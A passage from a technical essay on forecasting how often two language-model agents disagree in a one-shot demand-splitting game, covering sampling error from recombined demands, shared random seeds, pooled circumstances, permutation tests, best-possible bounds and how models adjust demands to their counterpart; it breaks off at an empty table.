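With 50 demands from each agent, recombination produces 2,500 pairs, but these are far from independent games because each of A's demands appears in 50 of them. If A happened to demand 70 more often than usual during recording, each extra demand of 70 would count in 50 pairs and raise the forecast.

The variance of the forecast takes this into account. With m demands from A and n from B, it is

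[(n − 1) × VA + (m − 1) × VB + θ(1 − θ)] / (m × n)

VA measures how much A's risk of disagreement varies with its demand. In the running example, A disagrees with B 10% of the time when it demands 50, 50% of the time when it demands 60, and every time it demands 70. The variance of these risks, weighted by how often A makes each demand, is 0.0841. VB is the same quantity for B, whose risks of 10%, 30% and 100% have a variance of 0.0681. The last term, θ(1 − θ), is the variance of a single game's outcome, here 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.1971.

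With 50 demands from each agent, the variance is

(49 × 0.0841 + 49 × 0.0681 + 0.1971) / 2,500 ≈ 0.00306

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 5.5 percentage points. If the two agents instead played 50 live games, the standard error of the observed disagreement rate would be √(0.1971 / 50), or about 6.3 points. Treating the 2,500 pairs as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.9 points.

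| Demands from each agent | Standard error with recombination | Standard error with that many live games |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

A standard error of 5.5 points still leaves a wide 95% interval around the forecast of 27%, from about 16% to 38%. Collecting more data on only one agent has limited value. With 1,000 demands from A but 50 from B, the standard error is 3.8 points, nearly all of it due to the small sample from B. To check a forecast against live games, the experimenter must also allow for the sampling error in those games.

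Recombining the 50 demands from each agent is equivalent to playing about 64 live games, a gain of 29%. This is less than the smallest gain that Reiley and Mullin reported. The size of the gain depends on what causes the disagreements. Part of the variance in outcomes comes from whether A's demand is high or low, part from B's demand, and the rest from the particular combination. Recombination nearly eliminates the last part because it pairs every demand from A with every demand from B. It doesn't reduce the first two parts because it adds no new demands.

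If A always demands 50, for instance, the outcome depends only on B. Recombination then copies each of B's demands 50 times, which adds no precision. The gain in precision is large when disagreement requires both agents to make high demands in the same game. Suppose each agent demands 60 one time in five and 40 otherwise. They disagree only when both demand 60, in 4% of games. With 50 live games the standard error is 2.8 points, and with 50 recombined demands from each agent it is 1.6. Matching that precision would take almost three times as many live games.

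The standard error can also be badly wrong when the sample contains no disagreements. If all 50 of A's demands and all 50 of B's are 50, both the forecast and its estimated standard error are zero. But either agent might demand 60 on rare occasions that the experimenter didn't record. A true disagreement rate of 5.8% would still produce no disagreements about one time in twenty, so 5.8% is a better upper limit than zero.

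All these figures depend on the recorded demands being independent draws from the situations the forecast is about. Repeated answers to one prompt usually aren't independent draws of this kind, so when an experimenter uses several answers to each of many prompts, it is sensible to estimate the error by resampling whole prompts rather than single answers.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Sampling error is avoidable when each demand, such as "50", is a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the experimenter can see the language model's scores for the possible tokens. As *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) points out, these scores give the exact distribution of answers, so a single call is enough for each prompt.

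The same scores also give forecasts for other temperatures, because a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature). If a model at temperature 1 demands 50 with probability 80% and 60 with probability 20%, two copies of it would disagree in 36% of games. At a temperature of 0.5, the 4-to-1 odds of demanding 50 become 16 to 1, and the forecast falls to 11%. At 0.2, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the copies would almost never disagree.

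This method doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before giving a number, because its demand depends on the reasoning, which varies between runs, so the experimenter must go back to sampling. The method also doesn't remove the differences between prompts.

### Forecasting self-play from one list

When both players are copies of the same agent, there is only one list of demands, and the experimenter should not pair a recorded demand with itself. Suppose an agent demands 40 or 60 with equal probability. Two copies disagree when both demand 60, which happens in 25% of games. An experimenter records four demands, two of which are 60. Only one of the six possible pairs contains two 60s, so the forecast is 17%. If the experimenter also pairs each demand with itself, four of the 16 ordered pairs contain two 60s, and the forecast is 25%.

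The second method happens to be exactly right in this sample, but it averages 31% over many samples, whereas leaving out the self-pairs averages 25%. For an auction with the same arithmetic, Bergstrom and colleagues report that allowing self-pairs roughly halves the mean squared error, despite the bias. This appears to be a slip, because they give the error as 37/1024 when the correct figure is 37/512, almost identical to the 7/96 they find without self-pairs. In their simulations of five-bidder auctions, allowing the same bid to appear more than once was more accurate in small experiments, and the two methods converged in large ones. With 50 recorded demands from the agent above, including the self-pairs would bias the forecast by only half a percentage point.

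A self-play forecast is also less precise than a forecast for two different agents, because an unlucky sample misstates the demands on both sides. *U Statistics*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, gives the main part of the variance when each game takes two demands from a single list. It is four times the variance of the risk of disagreement across the agent's demands, divided by the number of demands. In the running example, two copies of A would disagree in 51% of games, since they agree only when both demand 50. With 50 recorded demands, the standard error of this forecast is about 9.1 points, compared with 5.5 for A against B.

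The disagreement rate estimated from fifty live games between two copies of an agent would have a standard error of 7.1 points. Recombining the 100 demands from those games reduces the standard error to 6.4 points.

### Using the same demands for many pairs

Recombination saves little for a single pair of agents, but reusing each agent's list for every counterpart saves much more. With 20 agents and 50 demands from each, 1,000 demands are enough to forecast all 190 pairs, whereas 50 live games for every pair would take 19,000 demands.

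Alternatively, with the same effort, the experimenter could make more precise forecasts by collecting 950 demands from each of the 20 agents, or 19,000 in total. If every pair resembled A and B, the standard error of each forecast would be about 1.3 points, compared with 6.3 points for 50 live games per pair.

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* used this approach on a word game. Players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and they score less if others give the same answer. As in the demand game, the result depends on what the other players choose. The experiment covered six small open-source models, each sampled at temperatures spaced 0.05 apart, and 25 questions that paired a letter with a category. It collected 2,000 answers per question from each model at each temperature.

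If each model at each temperature counts as a separate agent, there are more than 190 agents and over 18,000 possible pairs. Once the answers exist, scoring another pair requires only arithmetic. Generating and checking all the answers took about a week of computing time on graphics processors. The standard error of the average scores was about 0.0045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The word game shows that the method is practical for language models, but because it involves no bargaining, it doesn't show whether their demands would be independent.

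Forecasts that reuse the same agent's list also share that list's sampling errors. Suppose A's list happens to contain eight demands of 70 instead of the expected five, and three fewer demands of 50. This raises the forecast for A against B by about five points. It also raises the forecast for A against any other agent that would accept A's demand of 50 more often than its demand of 70. All of A's forecasts may therefore be too high, and adding more counterparts won't reveal the error.

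Suppose a third agent, C, has the same distribution as B, and the experimenter records 50 demands from each of the three. The errors in the forecasts for A against B and A against C have a correlation of about 0.55. If A has 19 such counterparts, its average forecast across them has a standard error of 4.2 points. Treating the 19 forecasts as independent would understate this as 1.3 points and make A look reliably more or less prone to disagreement than it is.

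The shared error matters less when comparing A's counterparts with each other, because much of it cancels. The difference between the forecasts for B and C has a standard error of 5.3 points, whereas assuming independence would give 7.8.

A simple simulation handles both cases. Each round draws 50 demands at random from each agent's list, allowing repeats, and recomputes all 190 forecasts from the new lists. A thousand rounds show how much each forecast, average or difference varies. Within a round, each agent must keep the same new list for all its counterparts, because drawing a fresh list for every pair would remove the correlation between forecasts that share an agent.

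## What the independence assumption claims and how far it can mislead

A forecaster who combines two solo distributions "as if the demands were independent" makes two separate assumptions. The first, which this section calls *transfer*, is that each agent demands the same way against this counterpart as it did against the panel. The second is statistical *independence*, which means that in the games between A and B, a high demand from one side doesn't tend to coincide with a high or a low demand from the other. Below, "independence" refers only to this second assumption.

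Either claim can fail without the other. Suppose A usually demands 50 but always demands 60 against B. Independence holds because A's demand against B never varies, so it can't be related to B's demand. Transfer fails because A's solo distribution doesn't describe what A demands against B. Now suppose A demands 40 and 60 equally often against everyone, including B, but demands 60 only in games where B demands 40. Transfer holds, but independence fails because A's demand is related to B's.

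### From solo distributions to a forecast

The argument behind the solo forecast has five steps:

1. Against the panel, A demands x with probability a(x), and B demands y with probability b(y).
2. In games against B, A also demands x with probability a(x). This is transfer for A.
3. In games against A, B also demands y with probability b(y). This is transfer for B.
4. In those games, the probability that A demands x and B demands y is a(x) × b(y). This is independence.
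5. The two disagree exactly when x + y is more than 100, so their disagreement rate is the sum of a(x) × b(y) over all such pairs.

Step 1 is a measurement with sampling error, and step 5 follows from the rules of the game. The forecast can therefore be badly wrong only if the measurement is poor or one of steps 2 to 4 is false.

In the auctions that Bergstrom and colleagues describe, all three hold by design. Bidders can't adjust to particular rivals, and the experimenter draws each bidder's valuation separately. If everyone in a group received the same valuation, high bids would tend to occur together, and recombining bids across groups would give the wrong prices.

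### When separate sampling is enough

A language model's demand depends on its prompt and on the random numbers that the software uses to pick each token. Suppose that both agents move once and exchange no messages, and that each agent gets the same prompt in every game. Each agent's demand then varies only because its random numbers vary. If the software draws the two sets of random numbers separately, the demands must be independent, however clever or strategic the agents are.

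This doesn't guarantee transfer. A's prompt may contain B's name or a record of its past demands, and A may react to that in every game. If A always demands 60 when it sees B's name, and B behaves as in the running example, they disagree whenever B demands 50 or 60, which is 50% of the time instead of the forecast 27%, even though their demands are independent. Transfer is guaranteed only if the agents see the same prompts in the game as in the solo measurement, because an agent can't react to information it doesn't have.

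The independence assumption can also hold for two copies of one model. Their similarity only gives them the same distribution of demands, which the forecast already takes into account. For example, the earlier model demands 50 with probability 80% and 60 otherwise, so two copies disagree in 36% of games. If one copy demands 60, the probability that the other does too is still 20%. Someone who didn't know the distribution could learn about one copy by watching the other, but this wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

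Shared random seeds are an exception. A seed is the number from which software generates its random numbers, so two copies with the same seed and the same prompt will normally make the same demand. The copies in the example would then disagree only when both demand 60, which happens in 20% of games instead of 36%. For a model that demands 40 and 60 equally often, sharing a seed instead raises the disagreement rate from 25% to 50%.

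Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, recommend sharing random numbers between models to compare them with fewer samples. They point out that sharing changes which outputs occur together but leaves each model's own distribution unchanged. An experimenter who inspected each agent's demands separately would therefore notice nothing unusual.

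The models don't have to be identical for this to happen. One common sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two models share these random numbers, a large number favors the same token in both. Corvelo Benz and colleagues analyze the case of two possible answers, and their result applies directly to demands. Suppose A demands 60 with probability 30%, B does so with probability 50%, and both otherwise demand 40. They disagree when both demand 60, which happens in 15% of games if their random numbers are separate. If the numbers are shared, B demands 60 whenever A does, so they disagree in 30% of games.

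In their experiments, six models from the Llama family answered 500 questions with ten different seeds, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better. With shared random numbers, an 8-bit compressed version of one model tied with the original 24% more often. Its ties with two 4-bit versions rose by 11% and 15%. When two models were very different, sharing random numbers made essentially no difference to their benchmark scores. None of these experiments involved bargaining, but the sampler works the same way when the answer is a demand. The effect is probably weaker when the two prompts differ and the models reason at length, because the texts soon diverge and the shared random numbers then apply to different words.

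An experimenter who sets the same seed for every call to make results reproducible could create this problem by accident. The fix is to give each agent its own seed in each game, as Sinishaw and colleagues did for their self-play experiments.

### Dependence from pooled circumstances

The argument for independence depends on the prompts staying the same from game to game. In practice, roles, stakes and users' instructions vary, and pooling games that differ in these ways can make the two agents' demands dependent even when the software samples them separately.

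Here are two invented cases. In each, the two circumstances are equally common.

| Case | Circumstance | A demands | B demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels | A is "senior partner", B is "junior partner" | 60 | 40 | Agreement |
| Role labels | A is "junior partner", B is "senior partner" | 40 | 60 | Agreement |
| Stakes | High | 60 | 60 | Disagreement |
| Stakes | Low | 40 | 40 | Agreement |

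In both cases each agent demands 40 half the time and 60 half the time, so the solo forecast is 25%. The true disagreement rate is 0% with the role labels and 50% with the stakes. Transfer holds, since each agent would make the same mixture of demands against anyone, but independence fails because the label or the stake changes both demands at once.

The size of the error depends on how the two agents' probabilities move together across circumstances:

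true rate − solo forecast = Σ Cov(a(x | s), b(y | s))

Here a(x | s) is the probability that A demands x in circumstance s, and b(y | s) is the probability that B demands y. The covariance is taken across circumstances, weighted by how common they are, and the sum runs over all pairs of demands that total more than 100. In the table the only such pair is 60 and 60. In the stakes example, both probabilities are 1 in one circumstance and 0 in the other, so the covariance is +0.25. In the role-label example, one probability is 1 when the other is 0, so the covariance is −0.25.

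If only one of the agents reacts to the circumstances, every covariance is zero and pooling causes no error. The error is also small if both react mildly. Suppose each agent demands 60 with probability 70% when stakes are high and 30% when they are low, and otherwise demands 40. The solo forecast is again 25%, and the true rate is 29% (the average of 49% and 9%). Each agent's probability moves 20 points either side of its average, and the error is the product of the two movements, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 points.

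The remedy is to make a separate forecast for each circumstance and then average the forecasts:

forecast = Σ q(s) × θ(s)

where q(s) is the share of games played in circumstance s and θ(s) is the forecast for that circumstance alone. With the stakes, the two forecasts are 100% and 0%, which average to the correct 50%. With the role labels, both are 0%. The weights can also change without any new measurement. If 80% of future games will have high stakes, the forecast becomes 80%, whereas reweighting the pooled distributions would give 64%.

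Splitting the data this way makes the average only slightly less precise, because the errors in the separate forecasts partly cancel. But it works only for circumstances that the experimenter has recorded. If both agents run on the same hosted model and the provider updates it halfway through the experiment, both may start demanding more on the same day. An experimenter who didn't record the dates can't correct for this by splitting the data by date.

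Separate forecasts are probably most needed for the two roles, buyer and seller. Most models did better as sellers in TERMS-Bench. If that advantage also exists in one-shot demands, pooling the roles would make the forecast of disagreement too high, because whenever one agent was in the more demanding role, the other would be in the less demanding one.

### Splitting the forecast's error

Once A and B have played some games, it is possible to find out which claim caused an error. This requires a third number in addition to the solo forecast and the observed disagreement rate. The extra number is the *pair-specific forecast*, which uses the same formula as the solo forecast but takes each agent's demands from its games against the other. Adding and subtracting it gives

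observed rate − solo forecast = (pair-specific forecast − solo forecast) + (observed rate − pair-specific forecast)

The first bracket measures the effect of a failure of transfer, because both forecasts assume independence and differ only in whose games the demands came from. The second measures the effect of dependence, because it compares the demands as actually paired with the same demands paired at random.

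Suppose A and B from the running example, with a solo forecast of 27%, play 100 games:

| | B demands 40 | B demands 50 | B demands 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 7 | 33 | 10 | 50 |
| A demands 60 | 33 | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| A demands 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

They disagree in 27 games (10 + 7 + 10), which matches the solo forecast exactly. But A demanded 60 in 40% of these games, against 20% in its solo distribution. The pair-specific forecast is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 35%. The change in A's demands therefore added 8 points to the disagreement rate, and dependence removed 8, mostly because A's demands of 60 tended to meet B's demands of 40. If a change in the prompts removed the dependence, the disagreement rate would rise to 35%, and the solo forecast would be 8 points too low.

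The first bracket can also be small even when transfer fails. If B had also changed, demanding 40, 50 and 60 in 70%, 20% and 10% of games, the pair-specific forecast would have been 27% again, because A's tougher demands and B's softer ones would have cancelled out. Comparing each agent's distributions directly, as well as the forecasts, would reveal such changes.

### Reshuffling the logged games

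The pair-specific forecast is the average disagreement rate over all possible shuffles of B's demands among the logged games between A and B, with A's demands kept in order. In one shuffle, for example, A's demand in game 1 might be paired with B's demand from game 58. Shuffling preserves how often each agent made each demand against the other but breaks any link between their demands. In the example, the forecast is 35%.

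This average can be computed without shuffling, because it equals the result of recombining the two logged lists. The calculation includes the pairs that really met, which pulls the answer slightly towards the observed rate. This reduces the measured effect of dependence by only 1% with 100 games but by 10% with ten, so it is better to leave those pairs out.

Shuffling helps show whether the gap between 27% and 35% could be due to chance. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, explain the logic with an asset-market experiment. Traders had plenty of cash in three sessions and plenty of shares in four, and the three cash-rich sessions had the three highest average prices. If the treatment made no difference, all 35 ways of dividing the seven prices into groups of three and four would have been equally likely. Only two produce a difference at least as large as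 the observed one, in either direction, so the p-value is 2/35, or about 0.057.

For the demand game, the test goes as follows:

1. Count the disagreements in the log.
2. Shuffle B's demands among the games and count again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which the count is at least as far from the shuffled average as the real count is. This is the p-value.

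In the example, the shuffled counts average 35 with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Only about three shuffles in 1,000 give 27 or fewer disagreements, or 43 or more, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The other bracket is much less certain, because the 8-point gap between the two forecasts has a standard error of about 6 points if the solo distributions came from 50 demands per agent.

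The same method can show whether a recorded circumstance explains the dependence. As Holt and Sullivan note, an experimenter can restrict the shuffling to games that have something in common. If the stakes example has 100 games, half with high stakes, shuffling all of them together gives about 25 disagreements on average, compared with the real 50. Shuffling within each level of stakes always gives 50, so the stakes account for all of the dependence.

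The games must also be separate from one another, so an experimenter shouldn't shuffle individual rounds from one conversation. Holt and Sullivan describe a common, cautious solution of reducing each session to a single observation for this kind of problem. Here that could mean keeping only the first round.

A result may fail to reach statistical significance simply because there were too few games. In the milder stakes example, where dependence adds 4 percentage points to the disagreement rate, an experimenter would need roughly 300 games for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% level.

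Testing transfer requires a different shuffle. The experimenter pools A's demands against the panel with its demands against B, randomly reassigns the labels "panel" and "B", and checks how often the relabeled groups differ by at least as much as the original groups did. This is the same test as the one for asset prices.

### The range when the dependence is unknown

Before A and B have played each other, there is no log to shuffle, but their demand distributions still limit how often they can disagree, whatever the dependence between their demands. In the running example, the disagreement rate must be between 10% and 40%. The table gives the share of games with each combination of demands in the two extreme cases and under independence.

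| A's and B's demands | Total | Fewest disagreements | Independent | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 | 90 | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| 50 and 60 | 110 | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| 60 and 40 | 100 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 60 and 50 | 110 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 60 and 60 | 120 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 70 and 40 | 110 | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 70 and 50 | 120 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
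| 70 and 60 | 130 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| **Disagreement rate** | | **10%** | **27%** | **40%** |

A's demand of 70 and B's demand of 60 each lead to disagreement whatever the other agent demands, and each occurs in 10% of games. The disagreement rate is lowest when these two demands occur in the same games, so that they cause disagreement in 10% of games instead of 20%, and A's demands of 60 always coincide with B's demands of 40. It is highest when the two demands occur in different games and A's demands of 60 always coincide with B's demands of 50.

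A higher correlation between the two agents' demands does not necessarily mean more disagreement. The correlation is about +0.36 in the case with the fewest disagreements and −0.09 in the case with the most. A correlation coefficient is therefore a poor check for dependence here, and the shuffling test should count disagreements instead.

The limits can be found without constructing the pairings. Choose any number t as a cut-off for A, and use 100 − t as the cut-off for B. If the demands total more than 100, at least one of them must exceed its cut-off, so

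disagreement rate ≤ P(A demands more than t) + P(B demands more than 100 − t)

The upper limit is the smallest sum that any cut-off gives. In the example, this is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, at a cut-off of 50. A cut-off of 50 also shows that any two agents can't disagree more often than the sum of their chances of demanding more than half.

For the lower limit, note that the agents certainly disagree if A demands more than t and B demands at least 100 − t. Two events with probabilities p and q must overlap with probability at least p + q − 1, so

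disagreement rate ≥ P(A demands more than t) + P(B demands at least 100 − t) − 1

This time the best cut-off is the one that gives the largest value. With t = 60, the value is 0.1 + 1 − 1 = 0.1. If no cut-off gives a positive value, the lower limit is zero.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had asked for the best possible limits of this kind, and Makarov found them in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables* (1981). Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer gave a simpler proof in *Best-possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum* (1987). They used *copulas*, functions that join two separate distributions into a joint one. A copula describes only the dependence, so they could hold the two distributions fixed and search over every way of linking them. Independence corresponds to the copula that multiplies the two cumulative probabilities.

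The inequalities show only that the rate can't go outside the limits. It is harder to establish whether some form of dependence reaches them. In *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Zhang and Richardson (2024) correct several mistakes in later work on this question and prove that both limits can be reached if at least one of the two quantities is discrete, as whole-number demands are. With continuous demands, the rate may only be able to approach the upper limit. For example, two agents that are each equally likely to demand any amount from 0 to 100 could disagree in 99.9% of games but not in all of them, because their average demands total exactly 100.

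Zhang and Richardson also stress the difference between a total below some number and a total at or below it. In the running example, if totals of exactly 100 counted as disagreement, the range would be 50% to 80% instead of 10% to 40%. They found that an earlier published formula for the difference between two quantities gives limits that are too loose for discrete data. A forecaster who treats disagreement as a comparison between A's demand and the amount B leaves could get an upper limit that is too high with that formula.

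How wide the range is depends heavily on the distributions:

| Demands | Solo forecast | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always 50, B as in the running example | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Running example | 27% | 10% | 40% |
| Both 40 or 60, equally often | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Both anywhere from 30 to 60, equally likely | 22% | 0% | 67% |
| Both anywhere from 0 to 100, equally likely | 50% | 0% | 100% |

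If one agent always makes the same demand, the two agents' demands cannot be dependent, and only one disagreement rate is possible. For agents that demand 40 or 60 equally often, the role labels and the stakes produce the two extremes of the range, so pooling circumstances can make the prediction as wrong as any other source of dependence can. The disagreement rate can approach the last two upper limits but not reach them.

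Summarising the demands as bell curves would lose most of this information. Formulas from Frank and colleagues show that when two bell curves have equal standard deviations and averages that total 100, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The running example meets both conditions, but its actual demands limit the rate to a range 30 points wide.

All of these limits take the two distributions as given, so they may not hold when transfer fails. If A always demands 60 against B and B keeps its solo distribution, the disagreement rate is 50%, above the supposed maximum of 40%. If B responds by always demanding 40, the rate is 0%, below the supposed minimum of 10%.

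*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends Makarov's limits to distributions that may be somewhat wrong. It measures the error by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. This is a poor measure for the demand game, where raising a demand from 50 to 51 can turn agreement into disagreement.

A safer question is what share of an agent's demands might change, regardless of how far they move. If at most 5% of A's probability and 5% of B's would shift to other demands when they face each other, each limit can move by at most 10 points. The range in the running example would then be 0% to 50% at its widest. If 30% shifted for each agent, the upper limit could be as high as 100%, and the solo distributions would no longer limit how often the two agents disagree.

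## How demands change with the counterpart

The solo forecast assumes that an agent makes the same demands of everyone. This assumption is most likely to fail when the agent believes its counterpart is *firm*, meaning that the counterpart usually demands more than panel members do. The agent *ignores* the firmness if it makes its usual demands, *yields* if it demands less than usual, and *matches* if it demands more.

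Yielding makes sense for an agent that wants the most points from a single game, because a smaller share is better than nothing. Matching risks leaving both agents with nothing, but an agent might do it to punish greed, to discourage high demands in later games, or because it takes the counterpart's usual demand as a sign of what is customary.

### A linear model of the response

The simplest model makes the agent's average demand a straight-line function of its estimate of the counterpart:

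average demand = m + s × (e − r)

Here m is the agent's average demand against the panel, r is the average demand of the panel's members, and e is the agent's estimate of what this counterpart usually demands. The slope s is zero if the agent ignores the counterpart's firmness, negative if it yields to firmer counterparts, and positive if it matches their firmness.

An agent that knew the counterpart's exact demand and claimed the remainder would have a slope of −1. An agent that is unsure of the demand may have a slope nearer zero.

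The solo forecast misses the agent's average demand by s × (e − r). This error is small if the agent barely responds to its counterpart (s is near zero) or if the counterpart resembles the panel (e is near r). Even an agent with a steep slope is therefore predictable against a counterpart similar to the panel.

An experimenter can estimate the slope by giving the agent two prompts that differ only in whether the counterpart usually demands 45 or 55. The estimated slope is the change in the agent's average demand divided by 10. With 50 demands against each counterpart and a standard deviation of 6.6, as in the running example, its standard error would be about 0.13. Adding a third counterpart would test whether the response is a straight line.

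### The running example with a firm counterpart

In the running example, A demands 50, 60 or 70 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 54. B's demands average 46 against its panel. Suppose the panel's members demand 44 on average, so A demands ten points more than B's usual opponents, and B knows this. The table shows what happens if B ignores the difference, yields to it or matches it.

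| B's response | B demands 40 | B demands 50 | B demands 60 | Disagreement | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | 50% | 40% | 10% | 27% | 37.5 | 32.0 |
| Yields | 90% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 45.8 | 35.9 |
| Matches | 0% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 17.5 | 17.5 |

When B yields, A's demands of 50 never lead to disagreement. A's demands of 60 do so only when B demands 50, which is rare, and this adds 2 percentage points to the disagreement rate. A's demands of 70 always lead to disagreement, which adds another 10 points, for a total of 12%. When B matches, the two agree only if both demand 50. This happens in 35% of games, so they disagree in the other 65%. The solo forecast is a 27% disagreement rate in all three cases.

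B's average demand falls by 5 points when it yields (a slope of −0.5) and rises by 9 when it matches (a slope of +0.9). But these slopes don't determine the disagreement rate. If B lowered every demand by 5 points, to 35, 45 and 55, its average would fall as much as in the table, but the disagreement rate would stay at 27%, because 45 is still too high when A demands 60, and 55 when A demands 50. Yielding reduces disagreement only if it lowers some of B's demands enough to make them compatible with A's.

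B gains about 4 points by yielding, while A gains more than 8 without changing anything. If B matches A instead, it loses nearly half of its payoff. An agent that cares only about points from this one game would therefore not match A, so if B does, it must have some other aim or be mistaken about A.

### When both agents respond

If both agents yield, they avoid disagreement but leave part of the pie unclaimed. Suppose B yields as in the table, and A, believing that B is firm, demands 40 with probability 0.8 and 50 otherwise. Their demands never exceed 100 in total, but they average only 83. When B alone yields, the agents collect a combined 81.7 points. A's yielding removes the remaining disagreement but raises their combined payoff by only 1.3 points, because unclaimed points replace the points lost to disagreement. A's own payoff falls from 45.8 points to 42.

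The opposite problem arises when each agent expects the other to yield. If A expects B to demand 40, A's best reply is to demand 60. If B expects the same of A, B also demands 60, and they disagree every time.

In the linear model, the result depends on whether each agent responds to the other's usual demand or to the reply it expects from the other. Suppose two agents each demand 60 on average against panels that average 50, and both have a slope of −1. If each responds to the other's usual demand of 60, both lower their demands to 50 and split the pie equally. If each instead expects the other to come down to 50, both stay at 60.

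If both agents make the same demand and predict each other correctly, then d = 60 − (d − 50), so each demands 55 and the total is 110. A steeper negative slope lowers the total, but not to 100. At a slope of −3, for example, each demands 52.5. The total stays above 100 for any negative slope because each agent yields only when it expects the other to demand more than 50, so if both are right, both must be demanding more than 50. With a slope of +0.5, each demands 70.

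### What an agent must know in order to respond

When both sides move once, an agent can respond only to what it learned about the counterpart beforehand. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses games to study AI safety risks, asked a model each role's question without telling it anything about the opponent. Answers collected in self-play could therefore be validly recombined into games between different models.

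A deployed agent will often know more about its counterpart. The least informative clue is a label, such as "a person" or the name of a model, because the agent must rely on its own idea of how people or that model behave. A reputation, such as "usually demands 60", gives the estimate e directly, if the agent believes it. A record of past play lets the agent form its own estimate, but the counterpart's past demands also depended on whom it was facing. If A demanded 60 from opponents it expected to yield, those demands overstate how firm it will be with others.

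The most informative clue is the counterpart's decision procedure, because an agent that knows the procedure can work out what the counterpart will demand when facing that agent. Two copies of a model come close to having this knowledge, because each can reason that the other will probably reach the same conclusion and that 50 is the highest demand both can make safely. The argument is weaker for two different models, even highly rational ones, because they may notice different evidence or model the problem differently and so make different demands.

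### Labels: a person or an AI

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested how much a label alone changes a language model's behaviour. They had six models play the proposer in an ultimatum game, and told them only whether the responder was a person or another AI. The amount to split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a user in the other half. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, after finding little variation across 100 repetitions.

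The proposer's demand in this game is the share it keeps. On average, GPT-5 mini kept 92% of the pie and Llama 3.2 kept 32%. The next table shows how many points each model's demand changed when the responder was a person instead of an AI. The figures combine coefficients from a regression that holds the size of the pie constant.

| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | −20 | −37 |
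| Gemma 3 (27B) | +8 | +40 |
| GPT-5 mini | −11 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −33 | −1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | +22 | −15 |
| Mistral (7B) | −15 | −1 |

Most of the models demanded less from a person, but Gemma demanded more, and Llama 3.3 demanded more in some cases and less in others, depending on whom it was playing for. The effect of a label therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

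The effect of the opponent also depended on the stake. When DeepSeek played for itself against a person, it demanded half of the pie at every stake. Against another AI, its demand rose from about 46% of a $10 pie to about 94% of a $10,000 pie. It demanded about 4 points more from people than from AIs at $10 and about 44 points less at $10,000, so the average difference of −20 points is a poor estimate for either stake. A solo distribution that pooled both kinds of opponent at $10,000 would mix demands of about 50% with demands of about 94%.

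When the models demand less from people, they appear to be yielding, since people are known to reject low offers. Many of the models' written explanations also describe rejection as the main danger and recommend giving up some of the pie to avoid it. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably reveal what produced an offer. In the February version of the paper, they suggested that training models to be helpful and polite might have made them too generous. In the abstract of the revised National Bureau of Economic Research version, they instead conclude that the very generous offers reflect the risk of rejection.

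An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the responder accepts any offer. The model should then demand more if its generous offers were meant to avoid rejection, but should keep making them if they came from politeness.

Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for the smallest share they would accept. When playing for itself, Llama 3.2 set a threshold 43 points higher for a human proposer than for an AI, while Llama 3.3 set one 25 points lower. Llama 3.2 thus offered more to people than to AIs, but also required a larger share from people when they made the offer.

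These results show that a label can move a demand by tens of points, but they don't provide slopes for a sealed-demand game. Several of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and in an ultimatum game the responder sees the offer before answering. *Is there As-if-Bargaining?* compared experimentally how people play the two games and found significant differences in average demands and in how demands changed with what the players received if they failed to agree. Only a minority of participants played both games the same way.

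### Descriptions and past play

Zhang and Sarkar gave their four models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro) more information about the opponent than a label. Some prompts described an opponent at one of ten levels in the level-k model, from a "greedy" level 0 that tried to claim as much as possible to level 9. In other prompts, the model got no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past demands against other players.

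Their modified payoff rule, which still gives the lower demand 80% of its value when the two demands add up to more than the pie, reverses the correct response to a firm opponent. Suppose the pie is 20 and the opponent will demand 15. A model that yields and demands 5 receives 5, but one that demands 14 receives 11.2. Whenever the opponent demands 12 or more, the best reply is to demand one less than the opponent, so the best reply rises with the opponent's demand at a slope of +1. Under the ordinary rule, which Affonso used, a demand of 14 against 15 earns nothing, so the model should yield and the correct slope is −1.

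The study can show how well these models turn information about an opponent into a demand. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the demand the researchers counted as correct, with 200 trials in each cell.

| Model | Opponent described | 30 past demands |
|---|---|---|
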